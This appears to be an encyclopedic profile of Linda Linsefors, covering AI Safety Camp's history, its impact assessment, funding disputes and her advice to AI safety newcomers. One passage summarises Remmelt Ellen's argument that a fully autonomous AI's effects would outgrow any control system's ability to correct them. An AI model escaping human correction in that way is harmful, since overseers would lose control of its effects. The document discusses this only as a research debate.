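# Linda Linsefors on AI Safety Camp and building the AI safety field

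## How Linsefors started AI Safety Camp and how its format changed

Linda Linsefors is a physicist who started AI Safety Camp (AISC), a part-time online programme in which small teams, mostly of newcomers, spend about three months on one AI safety project. AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of it is alignment, the problem of getting such systems to pursue what people want them to. Linsefors has done research of her own, but most of her public record is field-building, which means bringing people, money and institutions into a research field.

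Linsefors has a doctorate from Université Grenoble Alpes on loop quantum gravity, an attempt at a quantum theory of space and time. When the camp's organisers introduced themselves in their February 2018 proposal, *AI Safety Research Camp*, she had studied AI and AI safety online for about a year. She worked at the Integrated Science Lab in Umeå, Sweden, developing tools for analysing how information flows through networks, and hoped to work on AI safety full time soon. She later co-founded AI Safety Support, which gave career help to people entering the field, and helped to organise four of the camp's first ten editions. On her forum profile, she calls herself an "AI safety student/researcher/organiser".

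The 2018 organisers wanted to help people who worried about AI start doing research on it. Few experts had time to train newcomers, so the camp had to need little of their time. Teams would choose a narrow question, work on it together, and ask an experienced researcher for a few hours of feedback when they chose the question and when they had a draft. The camp had no teachers, and it was not meant to persuade anyone that alignment mattered, since applicants had to believe that already.

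The organisers admitted that this design would favour incremental work, since a question on which a new team can make progress within weeks is usually a small extension of a recent paper. They accepted this because part of their aim was to produce researchers, who could take bigger risks later.

### The first camp

AI Safety Camp grew out of Linsefors's search for AI safety researchers to work alongside in a supportive environment, according to an account of the first camp she co-wrote in 2018. In November 2017 she went to Effective Altruism Global in London, a conference of the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. She was looking for a "multiplayer solution", one that would also help others in her position. After several corridor conversations, she had a vague plan to rent a venue and invite people to try doing research together.

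Tom McGrath, a mathematics PhD student, overheard Linsefors describing the idea for the camp at an office hour held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She met Remmelt Ellen while couchsurfing, and they set up a Facebook group and a form for registering interest. Nandi Schoots and David Kristoffersson found the group and joined the first call. The core team, all volunteers, came together within a week and was spread over several countries.

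They planned a small pilot on Gran Canaria in April 2018, in a flat for twelve, and a full camp in July. But 32 people applied, most with good applications, so the team booked an entire hostel and ran the full camp three months early. The organisers later listed problems caused by the hurry, including rushed documents and too little time spent comparing venues. Most of the organisers were exhausted afterwards and did not want to run a second camp, so some of the participants took it on.

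Of the 32 applicants the organisers accepted 25. Four of those could not come, which left 21 people in five teams. The teams prepared online for about six weeks, reading papers or drafting proposals, and then spent ten days together. The camp cost €11,572, or about €551 per participant, leaving out some items that the organisers paid for themselves and all of their unpaid work. (In AI Safety Camp's own later statistics the figures differ a little: 31 applicants, 27 accepted, 20 present, €579 each.)

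The teams spent most of the ten days working on their research. On the fifth and sixth days, the organisers ran sessions to help stuck teams make progress. A few participants found these surprisingly useful, but they took up daylight hours that the teams wanted for research, so the organisers advised later camps to make most of them optional and hold them in the evening. The organisers were more positive about activities that participants set up themselves, such as a talk on the game-playing program AlphaZero, and recommended that research events leave room for them. Linsefors later also organised unconferences, where participants propose and run the whole programme.

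The organisers kept the two goals they had set for the July camp: at least three draft papers that the research community considered promising, and at least three participants getting funding or a research role in AI safety or strategy within a year. It was too early to judge the first goal, with one paper in preparation. The camp reached the second in less than a month, but it was a fairly low bar because many participants were already junior researchers. The only funding the organisers reported was from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to one of the five teams, so a single funding decision may account for most of that result.

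### Two design problems and what became of them

The organisers reported several problems with the first camp. They had accepted people on condition that they found a team, which left applicants unsure whether they had a place. This problem arose because the organisers were choosing people, forming teams and setting topics all at the same time. They could instead have chosen people first and built teams around them, formed teams first and let them choose topics, or set the topics first and then seen who fit. One team of five also had to split because its topic was too small for five people, and the organisers suggested a limit of four.

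The other problem was getting outside advice, because senior researchers replied slowly to requests to advise a team. Answers might come too late if the organisers waited until the topics were settled, but writing earlier would mean asking people who turned out to specialise in something else. In the end the teams had to chase advisers themselves.

Participants' ratings fit this account. In AI Safety Camp's statistics, team formation scored 3.39 at the first camp, compared with 4.5 for the research sprint. At the second camp, near Prague, team formation rose to 3.95, while the choice of topics fell from 4.17 to 3.19. About twenty people answered each time, so this is weak evidence, but the new organisers seem to have shifted the difficulty from forming teams to choosing topics.

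The table shows the size of each edition, taken from the same statistics. For AISC8 to AISC10, the participant count is the sum of project leads and team members.

| Edition | Dates | Place | Organisers | Participants | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1 | April 2018 | Gran Canaria | 6 | 20 | 5 |
| AISC2 | October 2018 | near Prague | 6 | 27 | 10 |
| AISC3 | April–May 2019 | Madrid | 8 | 28 | 9 |
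| AISC4 | May 2020 | online | 7 | 24 | 6 |
| AISC5 | January–May 2021 | online | 5 | 22 | 12 |
| AISC6 | January–June 2022 | online | 4 | 45 | 13 |
| AISC7 | October 2022 | near Prague | 2 | 11 | – |
| AISC8 | January–June 2023 | online | 3 | 79 | 16 |
| AISC9 | January–April 2024 | online | 2 | 146 | 29 |
| AISC10 | January–April 2025 | online | 3 | 187 | 31 |

The fourth camp was planned for Toronto but moved online in the first spring of the Covid-19 pandemic. It still lasted only ten days. From the fifth camp on, the online camp ran for months, which let people take part alongside a degree or a job. For the sixth, mentors picked the topics, and applications rose from 39 to 229. The seventh was a small, invitation-only meeting held in person, and it cost roughly $2,000 per person.

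The most important change came with AISC8 in 2023, the first edition since Gran Canaria that Linsefors helped to organise. The camp now built its teams around project leads (at first called research leads), who each propose a project, choose its team and work on it with them. Each project therefore starts with a topic and someone committed to it, and the rest of the team joins afterwards. By AISC9 the leads were reviewing applications themselves, so applicants got into the camp by getting into a team. The new format also makes the camp much less dependent on outside advisers, because each team has a member who already knows the topic and has thought about how to tackle it.

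### How an edition runs now

For the eleventh edition, in early 2026, AI Safety Camp published a full timetable in its invitation to project leads. It went as follows.

1. By 28 September 2025, would-be leads sent in a proposal. It could be unfinished, and the idea could be someone else's as long as they cited the source.
2. Over the next three weeks the organisers helped to improve it, mainly by commenting on the document. Everyone who applied on time got at least one call with an organiser. Former project leads and a few other trusted people also gave feedback.
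3. The leads handed in a refined version by 19 October, and the organisers judged only that version.
4. On 25 October the accepted proposals were due to go up on the camp's website, and applications to join the teams opened. AI Safety Camp later gave 23 November as the closing date, a week after the one first planned.
5. The leads had until 21 December to choose their teams.
6. After an opening weekend on 10 and 11 January 2026, the projects ran until 19 April. Teams met weekly and otherwise set their own hours. Final presentations followed in late April, and teams that worked well together could carry on for as long as they liked.

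The organisers judge a proposal on four things. The lead has to provide a theory of change, which is an explanation of how the project's success would make the world safer. The plan has to suit a remote team working for three months. The organisers also consider possible harm, most often the risk that a project speeds up AI capabilities, and they reject any project they think would help capabilities more than safety. Finally, they ask whether the lead has the skill, time and commitment not to let the team down.

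Leads of research projects need some research experience; a year of a PhD or an earlier AI Safety Camp is enough. Stop/Pause AI projects aim to halt or slow AI development instead of making AI systems safer by technical means. Their leads must have overseen similar work or have a solid plan for recruiting teammates who have. For example, someone who wants to organise tech workers needs organising experience. All leads must commit at least ten hours a week. In the tenth edition, AI Safety Camp asked team members for the same commitment, which each person could make to only one team.

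### Why Linsefors says the format scales

AISC9, in early 2024, was the largest edition up to then and had the smallest staff. Linsefors counted 159 participants when it ended, and she and Ellen were the only organisers. Other counts are lower. The organisers mentioned 130 people in 26 projects near the start, and the statistics list 24 leads and 122 team members. The statistics' count gives 73 participants per organiser, compared with between three and four at the Madrid camp.

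In June 2023 AI Safety Camp had to freeze a year's worth of salary for three staff, and its operations coordinator had to leave, which left an unplanned staff of two. Linsefors took the result as proof that two people could run the camp if necessary. She was confident enough that the next edition would happen to offer bets at ten to one.

Linsefors explained this in a reply to a critic, under a fundraising appeal that AI Safety Camp (AISC) posted in early 2024. The critic had compared the camp with MATS, a selective full-time programme that pairs promising people with established researchers. Linsefors recommended MATS to anyone who could get in, but argued that it cannot grow much because it draws its mentors from a small pool of well-known people. AISC takes open applications from people who want to lead a project, many of them unknown, who gladly give their time in exchange for help with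 the work.

She also raised the concern that inexperienced leads would be guiding inexperienced teams, but argued that leading a project is much easier than general mentoring. The lead has to write a plan, with help where needed, and then take an active part in the work, which she thought largely made up for the lack of experience.

This explanation of why numbers could rise holds up, because each lead handles the interviewing and weekly guidance for about five people, and the organisers do none of it. The organisers still give individual feedback on every proposal, accepted or not, which Linsefors called the biggest bottleneck in the system. The shortage of experts that troubled the first camp therefore partly remains, but it now occurs at the start of the process and grows with the number of proposals. Applications to lead a project rose from 40 for AISC9 to 51 for AISC10. Linsefors conceded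 that with more staff they could help leads make better projects, and a third organiser, Robert Kralisch, joined for AISC10.

The camp also lost some of the connection between teams as its format changed. In most online editions, AI Safety Camp has asked participants how likely they would be to contact other participants for help. The average for people outside their own team fell from 3.28 in 2020 to 2.5 in 2023 and 2024, while the average for teammates never dropped below 4. A large online edition seems to be more like a collection of small projects with a shared opening weekend than a single camp.

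Her policy on which projects to accept also keeps the camp open to many people. She and Ellen disagree about AI risk. Under the AI Safety Camp appeal, she wrote that Ellen believes no one can make artificial general intelligence safe, and so wants only projects that aim to stop AI progress. Linsefors thinks alignment is probably possible but needs more time. They divided AISC9 into two streams, and each could accept projects without the other's consent. Linsefors accepted any project in her stream that had a reasonable plan, a theory of change that made sense on its own assumptions, and no large downside. She discussed that theory with every project lead. Her reason for accepting such a range was that the solution to alignment may well be something nobody has thought of yet, and that people find such things by following their own ideas. Under the 2018 proposal, small extensions of recent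 papers were preferred.

### Her break from organising, and the twelfth edition

AISC10 ran from January to April 2025, with 418 applicants for its teams. In the funding case for the next edition, AI Safety Camp announced that Linsefors would take a break from organising and stay on as an adviser. Ellen kept the Stop/Pause AI projects, and Kralisch took charge of the conceptual and technical research. The organisers said they could hire a third person to take over Linsefors's tasks. According to AI Safety Camp's fundraising page, $40,000 would pay for 25 projects, and $70,000 would pay for 35 projects and a third organiser.

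AISC11 went ahead in January 2026 as scheduled. While it was running, AI Safety Camp was raising money for a twelfth edition. The organisers wanted to examine the assumptions behind research proposals more rigorously during the application process, and they were considering incubating projects they chose themselves, particularly on slowing AI development. Both plans would mean more direction from the organisers than Linsefors had favoured. In their appeal, they listed only Kralisch and Ellen as contacts and mentioned seeking an additional organiser if donations reached the upper target of $180,000.

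*AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), a directory of ways into the field, listed team applications for the twelfth edition as opening on 13 November 2026 and closing on 29 November. If the organisers have kept to the previous year's pattern, project leads are choosing their teams in December for a January 2027 start.

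## What the evidence says about the camp's results, and the dispute over funding it

AI Safety Camp is mainly a training programme, so much of its value depends on how many people become AI safety researchers who would not have done so without it. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) estimated that 5 to 10% of participants became researchers because of the camp, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for each such researcher. The organisers quoted this cost estimate in a fundraising appeal the next day.

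Linsefors and her co-organiser, Remmelt Ellen, had commissioned the assessment themselves, paying $10,000 to the consultancy Arb Research. Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are both former participants with friends in the community. They declared this as a conflict of interest and disclosed that Linsefors and Ellen could comment before publication. According to Ellen, the main evaluator, Sam Holton, had no connection with the camp. But AI Safety Camp lists Arb among the organisations that grew out of conversations at the camp, and Holton named Leech as a typical example of the researchers it produces. Linsefors said that she and Ellen had wanted an honest answer, largely to test their own beliefs. Ellen agreed that the conflict was a reason to take the report "with a grain of salt".

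### How Arb arrived at its figures

Arb surveyed participants from every edition, and 24 of them, about a tenth, replied. It also searched the public records of 101 participants in AISC4, AISC5 and AISC6, the online editions of 2020 to 2022. Arb chose these editions because participants had had time to publish since, and because it expected online editions to vary less than those held in different places.

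Arb found that 21 of the 101 (20.8%) had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp but at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project and anything that followed from it. Some of them would probably have published anyway, so Arb removed everyone with earlier research experience in AI or a related field. That left 8 people (7.9% of the 101) whose careers had plausibly turned towards AI safety after the camp.

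In the survey, 4 of the 24 respondents (16.7%) said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, although Holton and Yagudin give the number as five elsewhere. Another 8 described it as a nudge in a direction they were already taking. People with strong feelings about a programme are more likely to answer a survey about it, so 16.7% is probably too high. If the camp made no difference to anyone who didn't reply, the rate falls to 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. Holton thought 7.9% was the most reasonable figure, and was 70% confident that the rate would be between 5 and 10% if the camp continued in the same way.

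The cost per counterfactual researcher is the yearly budget divided by the number of researchers produced, which is the number of participants times the conversion rate. Holton assumed 100 participants a year and used budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 from the organisers' proposals.

| Yearly budget | If 5% become researchers | If 10% become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 each | $6,000 each |
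| $300,000 | $60,000 each | $30,000 each |

The published range of $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher leaves out the best and worst results because it combines the cheap camp with the low conversion rate and the expensive camp with the high one. Arb had no data on whether spending more on a camp produces more researchers, which would justify this pairing. The organisers' cheapest plan, at $58,000, paid two people for four months, without stipends or continuing support for teams. Nobody knows whether such a camp would convert 5% of its participants. At the survey's lower bound of 1.6%, the cost per researcher would be about $37,000 to $187,000. None of these figures includes the participants' own time.

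### What could make the estimate wrong

Arb had no control group. Holton and Yagudin acknowledged that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so someone who starts publishing afterwards may not have needed it. Charlie Steiner's *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022), an evaluation the organisers did not commission, gives some support to this concern. Steiner was impressed by the participants, but found that the camp was full of people who had already been considering alignment for one to three years. Applicants whom the camp turned away would make a natural comparison group, but Arb did not follow them. There were plenty of them, since AISC6 had about five times as many applications as participants.

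Eight people is also a small number to extrapolate from. Even if Arb identified all eight correctly, statistical uncertainty means the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objected that the camps differed too much in format, leadership and participants to evaluate as one thing. Holton replied that this was why he trusted the tracking data more, since it came only from online editions. Leech added that the result probably doesn't generalise to in-person camps. The camp had mainly encouraged him to do research at all, and he guessed that this works twenty times better face to face.

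The online editions also varied in length and in who chose the topics. More importantly, none of them used the project-lead format that AI Safety Camp adopted in 2023, which donors have had to decide whether to fund ever since.

Arb did not try to judge the quality of anyone's research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher, made a case against the camp in a comment under Remmelt Ellen and Linsefors's *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024). He argued that a few people produce most of the value in research, so the number of researchers is a poor measure. He also found only two papers from 2022 or later on the camp's list. Lucius Bushnaq, an AISC6 participant, replied that the list had only eight papers, so the rate had hardly dropped, and that paper counts are a poor guide to quality anyway. Linsefors agreed that a few very successful alumni matter a lot. She had asked Arb to interview them for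 a planned second report about how much the camp had helped.

Holton roughly estimated in the comments that a million dollars would buy about 333 years of good research if each new researcher cost $30,000 and did ten years of it. Another commenter, Joel Becker, pointed out that Holton was comparing this with a model that discounts future work by 20% a year and values a research engineer at a tenth of a research scientist. Holton cut the figure to about 75 years, and noted that a three-year delay before people start would halve that. The cost per researcher is therefore of little use for judging value without an estimate of how much research each person goes on to do.

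### The comparison with MATS

Arb had no comparable data for MATS, the more selective full-time programme, so Holton compared the camp with the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individual AI safety researchers. Its grants for people learning the field came to about $53,000 a year each, and supporting a working researcher cost about $80,000. Holton tentatively concluded that creating a new researcher through the camp was slightly more valuable than funding a typical project. He also pointed out that more researchers would not help if the field mainly lacked money to pay them.

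Ryan Kidd, replying for MATS, called this a false comparison, because a funder can't support good researchers unless someone trains them first. Kidd thought training and mentorship were in shortest supply. MATS also aims mostly to speed up people who might have entered the field anyway, and counting only researchers who wouldn't otherwise have entered would miss that effect. Some people attend both programmes, which makes it hard to divide the credit. Holton largely agreed and described MATS as a next step for many of the camp's participants.

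Linsefors disagreed with both of them about the next step. She thought diagrams of a talent pipeline did more harm than good, because people's careers are not that linear. For example, one project lead from the previous year had come back as an ordinary team member, and she saw this as lending expertise to a project that could use it.

Marius Hobbhahn, who took part in the camp in 2021–22, found MATS more useful but guessed that the camp was about fifty times cheaper. Linsefors took this to mean the cost per participant. She put the camp at $600 to $3,000 and guessed $50,000 for MATS, including stipends, which makes MATS 17 to 83 times as expensive. A funder would also need a conversion rate for MATS to judge which programme achieves more per dollar.

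### What alumni have done, and how much of it is due to the camp

In its appeal for AISC11, AI Safety Camp counted 43 jobs in AI safety and 10 organisations founded by alumni. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, accounts for two of the founders and four of the jobs. In 2024 Holton and Yagudin estimated that camp projects had received roughly $600,000 in follow-on grants, with a median first grant of $20,000. A year later the organisers listed grants totalling $1.4 million. About 65% of that went to two projects. One, on policy for high-risk AI, received $594,000, and the other, Ellen's own project on the limits of controlling AI, received $305,000.

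These lists record what people did after the camp, and the camp's contribution varies a lot. AI Standards Lab is one of the clearest cases, since it began as a camp project. But the organisers also list AI Safety Support, which Linsefors co-founded. Rai Pokorny went from Google to OpenAI after taking part, and Holton thought the camp had probably played a smaller role in that move. Ellen judged that Adam Shimi, who wrote several of the listed posts, would probably have written about as many without the camp. The organisers consider jobs at OpenAI to be net negative, so by their own standards some entries count against the camp.

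It is reasonable to give the camp substantial credit for Bushnaq's career, but much less clear that it deserves such credit for Fabien Roger's. Holton considered Bushnaq, then a research scientist at Apollo Research, the most impactful of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal. Bushnaq says the project he started at AISC6 continued for two years, first on grants and then at Apollo. Without the camp, he thinks he would probably have found a job in AI safety at least a year later, and perhaps never. Roger was at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, in January 2024. Arb chose him as representative of the eight people whose careers had plausibly changed, but inferred the change from his record.

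Other alumni mainly credit the camp with getting them into the field sooner. JJ Hepburn, who later worked with Linsefors at AI Safety Support, estimated that it brought forward his full-time work in the field by at least 18 months. Ariel Gil of AI Standards Lab put the gain at a year or more. Arb's method doesn't count an earlier career start as a benefit of the camp, so its estimate may be too low in this respect.

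### Why the usual funders held back

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had paid for much AI safety work, collapsed in November 2022. The camp's organisers then froze $255,000 in case they had to return it. Money became scarcer across the field, but at least one funder also had doubts about the camp itself. Oliver Habryka assessed the 2023 edition for the Long-Term Future Fund and was unexcited by almost all of its research directions and project leads. He considered the leads much weaker than in earlier years. He thought about funding the few teams he liked, but recommended against any grant. Because the new format depended so heavily on the leads, he didn't think he could judge it well enough from the record of past camps.

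Ellen gave other reasons for the lack of money from Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in the field. He said its programmes didn't match what the camp does, and that he and Linsefors were unwilling to choose research topics to please a funder. He conceded that his public criticism of Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies hadn't helped. Linsefors stopped writing grant applications after the Long-Term Future Fund declined to pay her salary at AI Safety Support in 2021, so the camp's fundraising depended mostly on Ellen.

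The Stop/Pause AI projects worried some people who otherwise liked the camp. Peter Barnett, a 2021 participant, noted under Ellen and Linsefors's appeal that three of Ellen's four projects in 2024 involved communication, politics or advocacy. He feared that badly done advocacy would make people in AI safety look careless, and wanted the teams to study the measures before promoting them. Ellen replied that he had scoped each project carefully. One team, for example, would assess possible messages to the US Congress without sending any. He had approved that project on the condition that its lead could recruit people with experience in policy communication.

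A year later, Austin Chen gave $1,000 to the AISC11 appeal but hesitated to give more, partly because he found the stop/pause framing polarising. Linsefors answered that she supported all of the Stop/Pause AI projects because she thought alignment needed more time, and that she had suggested listing them first on the website. The 2024 and 2025 editions each had about five such projects and roughly five times as many others.

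### The dispute over Ellen's role

The disagreement became more personal in January 2025, when the organisers were raising money for AISC11. A former participant wrote that promoting campaigns against AI probably made the camp harmful overall. Habryka considered the aim of stopping AI reasonable, but said Ellen was the main reason he wasn't supporting the camp, and that he would otherwise have considered filling the funding gap himself. He thought Ellen's arguments made no sense and that Ellen stated false claims with great confidence. Many people near the camp had told him it had got worse, and he had heard three or four conversations in which people hesitated to join because of Ellen. His best guess was that closing the camp would be slightly good, because he hoped someone else would start something similar.

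The arguments concern whether anyone could keep a fully autonomous AI under control. Ellen holds that as such a system gains components, the number of ways they can interact with each other and their surroundings grows faster than any control system's ability to detect and correct the effects. Evolution would then select among the effects that escape correction, and some could eventually be lethal. Bushnaq had debated this with him during AISC6 and, by Ellen's account, held that a superintelligent system would be powerful enough to control those effects too.

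Linsefors replied that Ellen had so far accepted no projects that she would have rejected. Organisers have little involvement once a project is under way, so she did not see how his views had affected project quality. She also said she would be surprised if he was driving many people away. She added that Ellen handled only logistics for projects outside his own area, and that he was the only organiser who had stayed since the beginning. She would expect the camp to have a 50% chance of dying out each year without someone committed to it for the long term.

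Her reply is a good answer to the suggestion that Ellen let in weaker projects than she did. It is less useful for judging the projects' quality, because she deliberately set a low bar herself. In the comments on AI Safety Camp's appeal, she wrote that she would not be surprised if someone disliked most of the list. Habryka had complained about almost the whole list for the 2023 edition. On project quality, she and Habryka seem to disagree mostly about her low bar, and replacing Ellen would not settle that.

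There is little evidence on whether Ellen puts people off, and Habryka was relying on a handful of conversations. The organisers report that applications rose by 65% for AISC10, so the camp was not short of interest, but the best-informed people could still have been staying away.

Ellen objected that Habryka had passed judgement without giving specifics. Ellen could not tell whether the problem was his public criticism of AI companies, the intensity of his messages or the technical argument, which the philosopher Anders Sandberg and two mathematicians were trying to formalise at the camp. Habryka answered that people had already spent many hours giving Ellen detailed feedback.

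Bushnaq took a position between them. He thought Ellen was wrong about the technical question, and said the reports of declining quality gave him serious pause. But he had heard nothing like that himself, and asked for details that might change his decision to donate. He considered AISC6 excellent, even though Ellen had held the same views then and Linsefors had not been an organiser then either. He would rather support the camp again than hope something better would replace it. He also thought the usual donors had underrated the camp from the start.

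### How each appeal ended

The appeal for AISC10 began in December 2023. By late January 2024, five donors on the crowdfunding site Manifund had offered $7,000, and Bushnaq had given €5,000 outside the site. The organisers would receive the Manifund pledges only if these reached $28,000. After the site's staff extended the deadline by two weeks, the appeal passed that minimum and eventually raised $65,500. Other private donors gave $7,500. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made no main grant, but its individual recommenders, who can make small early grants, gave $30,000. By mid-2024, Ellen reported that the organisers had enough for back pay and the next edition's salaries. AISC10 ran as planned in 2025, but only team members in low-income countries received stipends.

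For AISC11, the organisers asked for at least $15,000 by 1 February 2025 and had $6,000 when they posted their appeal in January. They ended up with $45,115, far below the $300,000 that would have paid for stipends but slightly more than the $40,000 they needed for 25 projects. The edition went ahead in January 2026 with 27 projects, according to Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*.

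That same month, Ellen asked for at least $20,000 in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* and set a goal of $90,000. This time the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match every dollar donated until 31 March 2026. The Manifund appeal listed up to $90,000 in remaining matching funds, and a later version listed $50,000, which suggests donors had used about $40,000 in between. The organisers wanted up to $126,000 for basic running costs, and more to plan further ahead. Ellen was still appealing for donations on 9 March 2026.

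## Her advice to newcomers and her views on where money and effort should go

Linsefors and JJ Hepburn started AI Safety Support in May 2020 to help people who wanted to work on AI safety but had little institutional support. AI Safety Camp had limited places, while AI Safety Support offered to talk to anyone. Most of the people it helped were students with little or no income, so the founders relied on donations.

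Their longest-running project was an online discussion day, held twice a month. Each one had a talk on ongoing research followed by small-group discussions. The two sessions were at different times of day to suit people in the Americas and in Asia. The founders also kept a calendar of online events and a list of study guides and research agendas. In November 2020 they opened a mentorship scheme to anyone who wanted a mentor. Third-year PhD students and independent researchers with a few publications could be mentors, because they were already more senior than most people in such a new field.

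Both founders took calls from newcomers. The notes in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* describe Hepburn's calls. He met about two new people a week, mostly early in their careers, and tried to figure out who should talk to whom. He made it easy for them to get in touch, since people hate being rejected and delay approaching strangers, and he followed up afterwards. People procrastinated when he suggested applying for a grant, so he began asking them to draft an application instead, which at least got them to read the form.

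Linsefors left AI Safety Support in 2021. In a comment under *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, she wrote that the circumstances were "pretty bad" but that nobody working there was at fault. That July the Long-Term Future Fund paid Hepburn $25,000 for six months of one-to-one support. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) described the organisation's future as unclear and said the grant would also give him time to consider what to do next. EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)* also lists $200,000 for the organisation from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $200,000 from the Future Fund, which the founders of FTX financed.

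In *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, Hepburn (July 2023) announced that he was pausing AI Safety Support indefinitely. He was burnt out, and the money had run out while he waited for the Long-Term Future Fund to decide on another grant. A few days later he learned that the fund had not decided because it was short of money too. A private donor who could have paid for a whole year had held back, assuming the fund's silence meant it had concerns. Hepburn thought better communication would have helped applicants even if decisions took just as long.

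### What newcomers said they needed

In early 2021 AI Safety Support surveyed people about what was holding them back from careers in AI safety. Linsefors estimated that about half of the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos on the subject. She emailed the respondents answers to their wishes and published these as Linsefors (2021), *AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey Responses Responses*.

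| What people wanted | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Research experience with someone more senior | Apply to AI Safety Camp, to research groups' internships (very competitive), or to the mentorship scheme if it runs again. |
| A list of what employers look for | Nobody knows exactly. What matters most is having your own ideas about what research to do. |
| Jobs with lower entry requirements | Some AI companies hire research engineers, but competition is stiff. A PhD is exactly this kind of stepping stone. You can also apply for a grant and make your own path. |
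| A way in from other fields, such as economics | These fields probably have a lot to offer, but no established route exists. Find your own research question, and ask for help, because this is hard. |
| Decent pay, job security and visible results | Junior researchers don't get job security. If you need it, work in a field that pays well, then use your savings to fund yourself or someone else. Nobody can promise results. |
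| Academic journals | The Alignment Forum, where researchers post and comment publicly, is better than a journal. Some people she respects disagree. |
| A community | Make friends along the way, online for now and in person once the pandemic allows. |

She answered only the wishes she could help with, so the list probably makes the obstacles look easier to overcome than they were.

Her most demanding advice is to find your own research questions. She suggested learning enough to ask them, and then whatever you need to answer them. Logan, a grant-funded researcher quoted in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, thought that people already in the field should write research proposals for junior researchers instead. AI Safety Camp tried something similar in 2022, when mentors chose the topics. The later project-lead format is a compromise, since only one person on each team needs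 to bring an idea.

Speaking from memory, Linsefors said that somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents wanted help or resources that already existed but that they hadn't heard of. When she gave career advice, she also found that most people didn't know they could study the curriculum of AI Safety Fundamentals, a popular introductory course, on their own.

Linsefors was still maintaining AI Safety Support's resource page in December 2024, more than a year after the organisation closed. By then her advice about AI companies had become stricter. In 2021 she had mentioned DeepMind's research engineering jobs as a possible way into the field, but in *Lots of Links* she asks readers not to apply for jobs at companies such as OpenAI that advance AI capabilities, because that work leaves less time to solve the safety problem. She warns that even these companies' safety roles may not be good places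 for someone who cares about safety.

### Applying, being rejected and getting feedback

Linsefors (2023) concluded in *Reflections on applications, rejections and feedback* that only some application processes allow an organisation that has already made a decision to explain it in a minute. Applicants often ask why organisations can't do this, and Linsefors had made the same argument before she started judging applications.

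In what Linsefors calls an evaluative process, everyone who meets a fixed standard gets in. She spends most of her time on borderline cases, and she hasn't finished with an application until she knows why she is accepting or rejecting it, so telling the applicant why is little extra work. She dislikes giving bad news, so she imagines being the applicant and notices that she would want to know.

A competitive process has a fixed number of places. The evaluator skims for the strongest candidates and reads only those carefully, so most others fail because nothing in their application stood out. Sometimes an application gives a bad impression that the evaluator can't explain and has no reason to investigate, because there are plenty of similar candidates. Feedback based on such an impression would sound harsh and might not apply to the next evaluator. In these cases, Linsefors recommends telling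 everyone how strong the competition was and what it took to get in.

Applicants can therefore learn very little about their ability from being rejected in a competitive process. Linsefors also warns them that readers learn far less from an application than its writer imagines. Hepburn had seen this when he spoke to people he had turned down for a job. One had mentioned being part of a group without saying that they had founded it, and another had assumed that he would look them up online. Linsefors partly blames organisers, including herself, for not explaining what they want to know and how much applicants should write.

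She prefers to evaluate applicants against a set standard, even when this probably means missing some of the best ones. For one event she took the first 20 people who met the minimum standard. For another she limited advertising so that she wouldn't have to reject anyone for lack of space. A more accurate selection process means more work for everyone and still admits the same number of people, so she would rather put the effort into making room for more. For the same reason, she wanted grant programmes to give smaller amounts to more people.

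In her post, Linsefors went further and called it hubris to refine application processes too much, since she didn't believe anyone was good at selection. Joseph Lemien, who had been reading about organisational psychology, replied that an organisation can work out what it is looking for, find out what predicts it, and measure those predictors. He suggested following a large AI Safety Camp intake for some years to see which features of the applications went with later success. Linsefors conceded that good evaluation is possible when hiring for a specific role, and added a note that she had overstated her case. Lemien's test would be worth running, because the argument for admitting more people instead of choosing better depends on how unequal their contributions are. If a few people produce most of the valuable research, as Thomas Kwa argued when criticising the camp, then missing one of them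 is a large loss.

### Small events that participants run themselves

In August 2019 she held a four-day workshop that was open to complete beginners. It took place at the EA Hotel in Blackpool, a guest house for people working on effective altruist projects. The first day was an optional crash course in machine learning. On the second day the participants tried to solve AI safety, with some lectures alongside, and on the fourth they tried again and wrote down any good ideas. In Linsefors (2019), *Learning-by-doing AI Safety Research workshop*, she called it an experiment that might not produce anything useful, but promised that people would learn. The workshop filled up, and she ran another that year.

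An unconference for people with some experience followed at the hotel a few days later. Participants paid what they liked, and the cost was about £10 per person per day.

She later moved the unconference format online and wanted many more such events. In *Project Idea*, Linsefors (2023) proposed hiring one person for a year to run three or four online unconferences, each for people working on a single cause. She would help with the first and then only advise. The budget was $40,000 to $85,000, mostly for the organiser's salary. She reasoned that effective altruism was growing faster than its leaders could keep track of, and that participants who set their own programme don't need leaders to know what they want. Online events also reach people who can't get a visa or take a week off, and busy people can drop in for a single session.

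The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences, had already turned the idea down in May 2022. Ollie Base wrote that he wasn't confident in the unconference model, that he wanted to work closely with whoever tested new online events, and that he would probably fund a general virtual conference soon. Linsefors answered that the Centre shouldn't be the only one experimenting, and that a general conference can't replace one where everybody works on the same problem. She acknowledged that she had seen badly run unconferences and thought this might explain his doubts. Severin Seehrich, who had attended an online event she co-organised, vouched for her ability. His praise is stronger evidence of her skill as an organiser than of the plan's merit, because the plan relied on someone else learning to run the events. The format did continue in AI safety, where other people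 announced online unconferences in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

### Which projects give the most for the money

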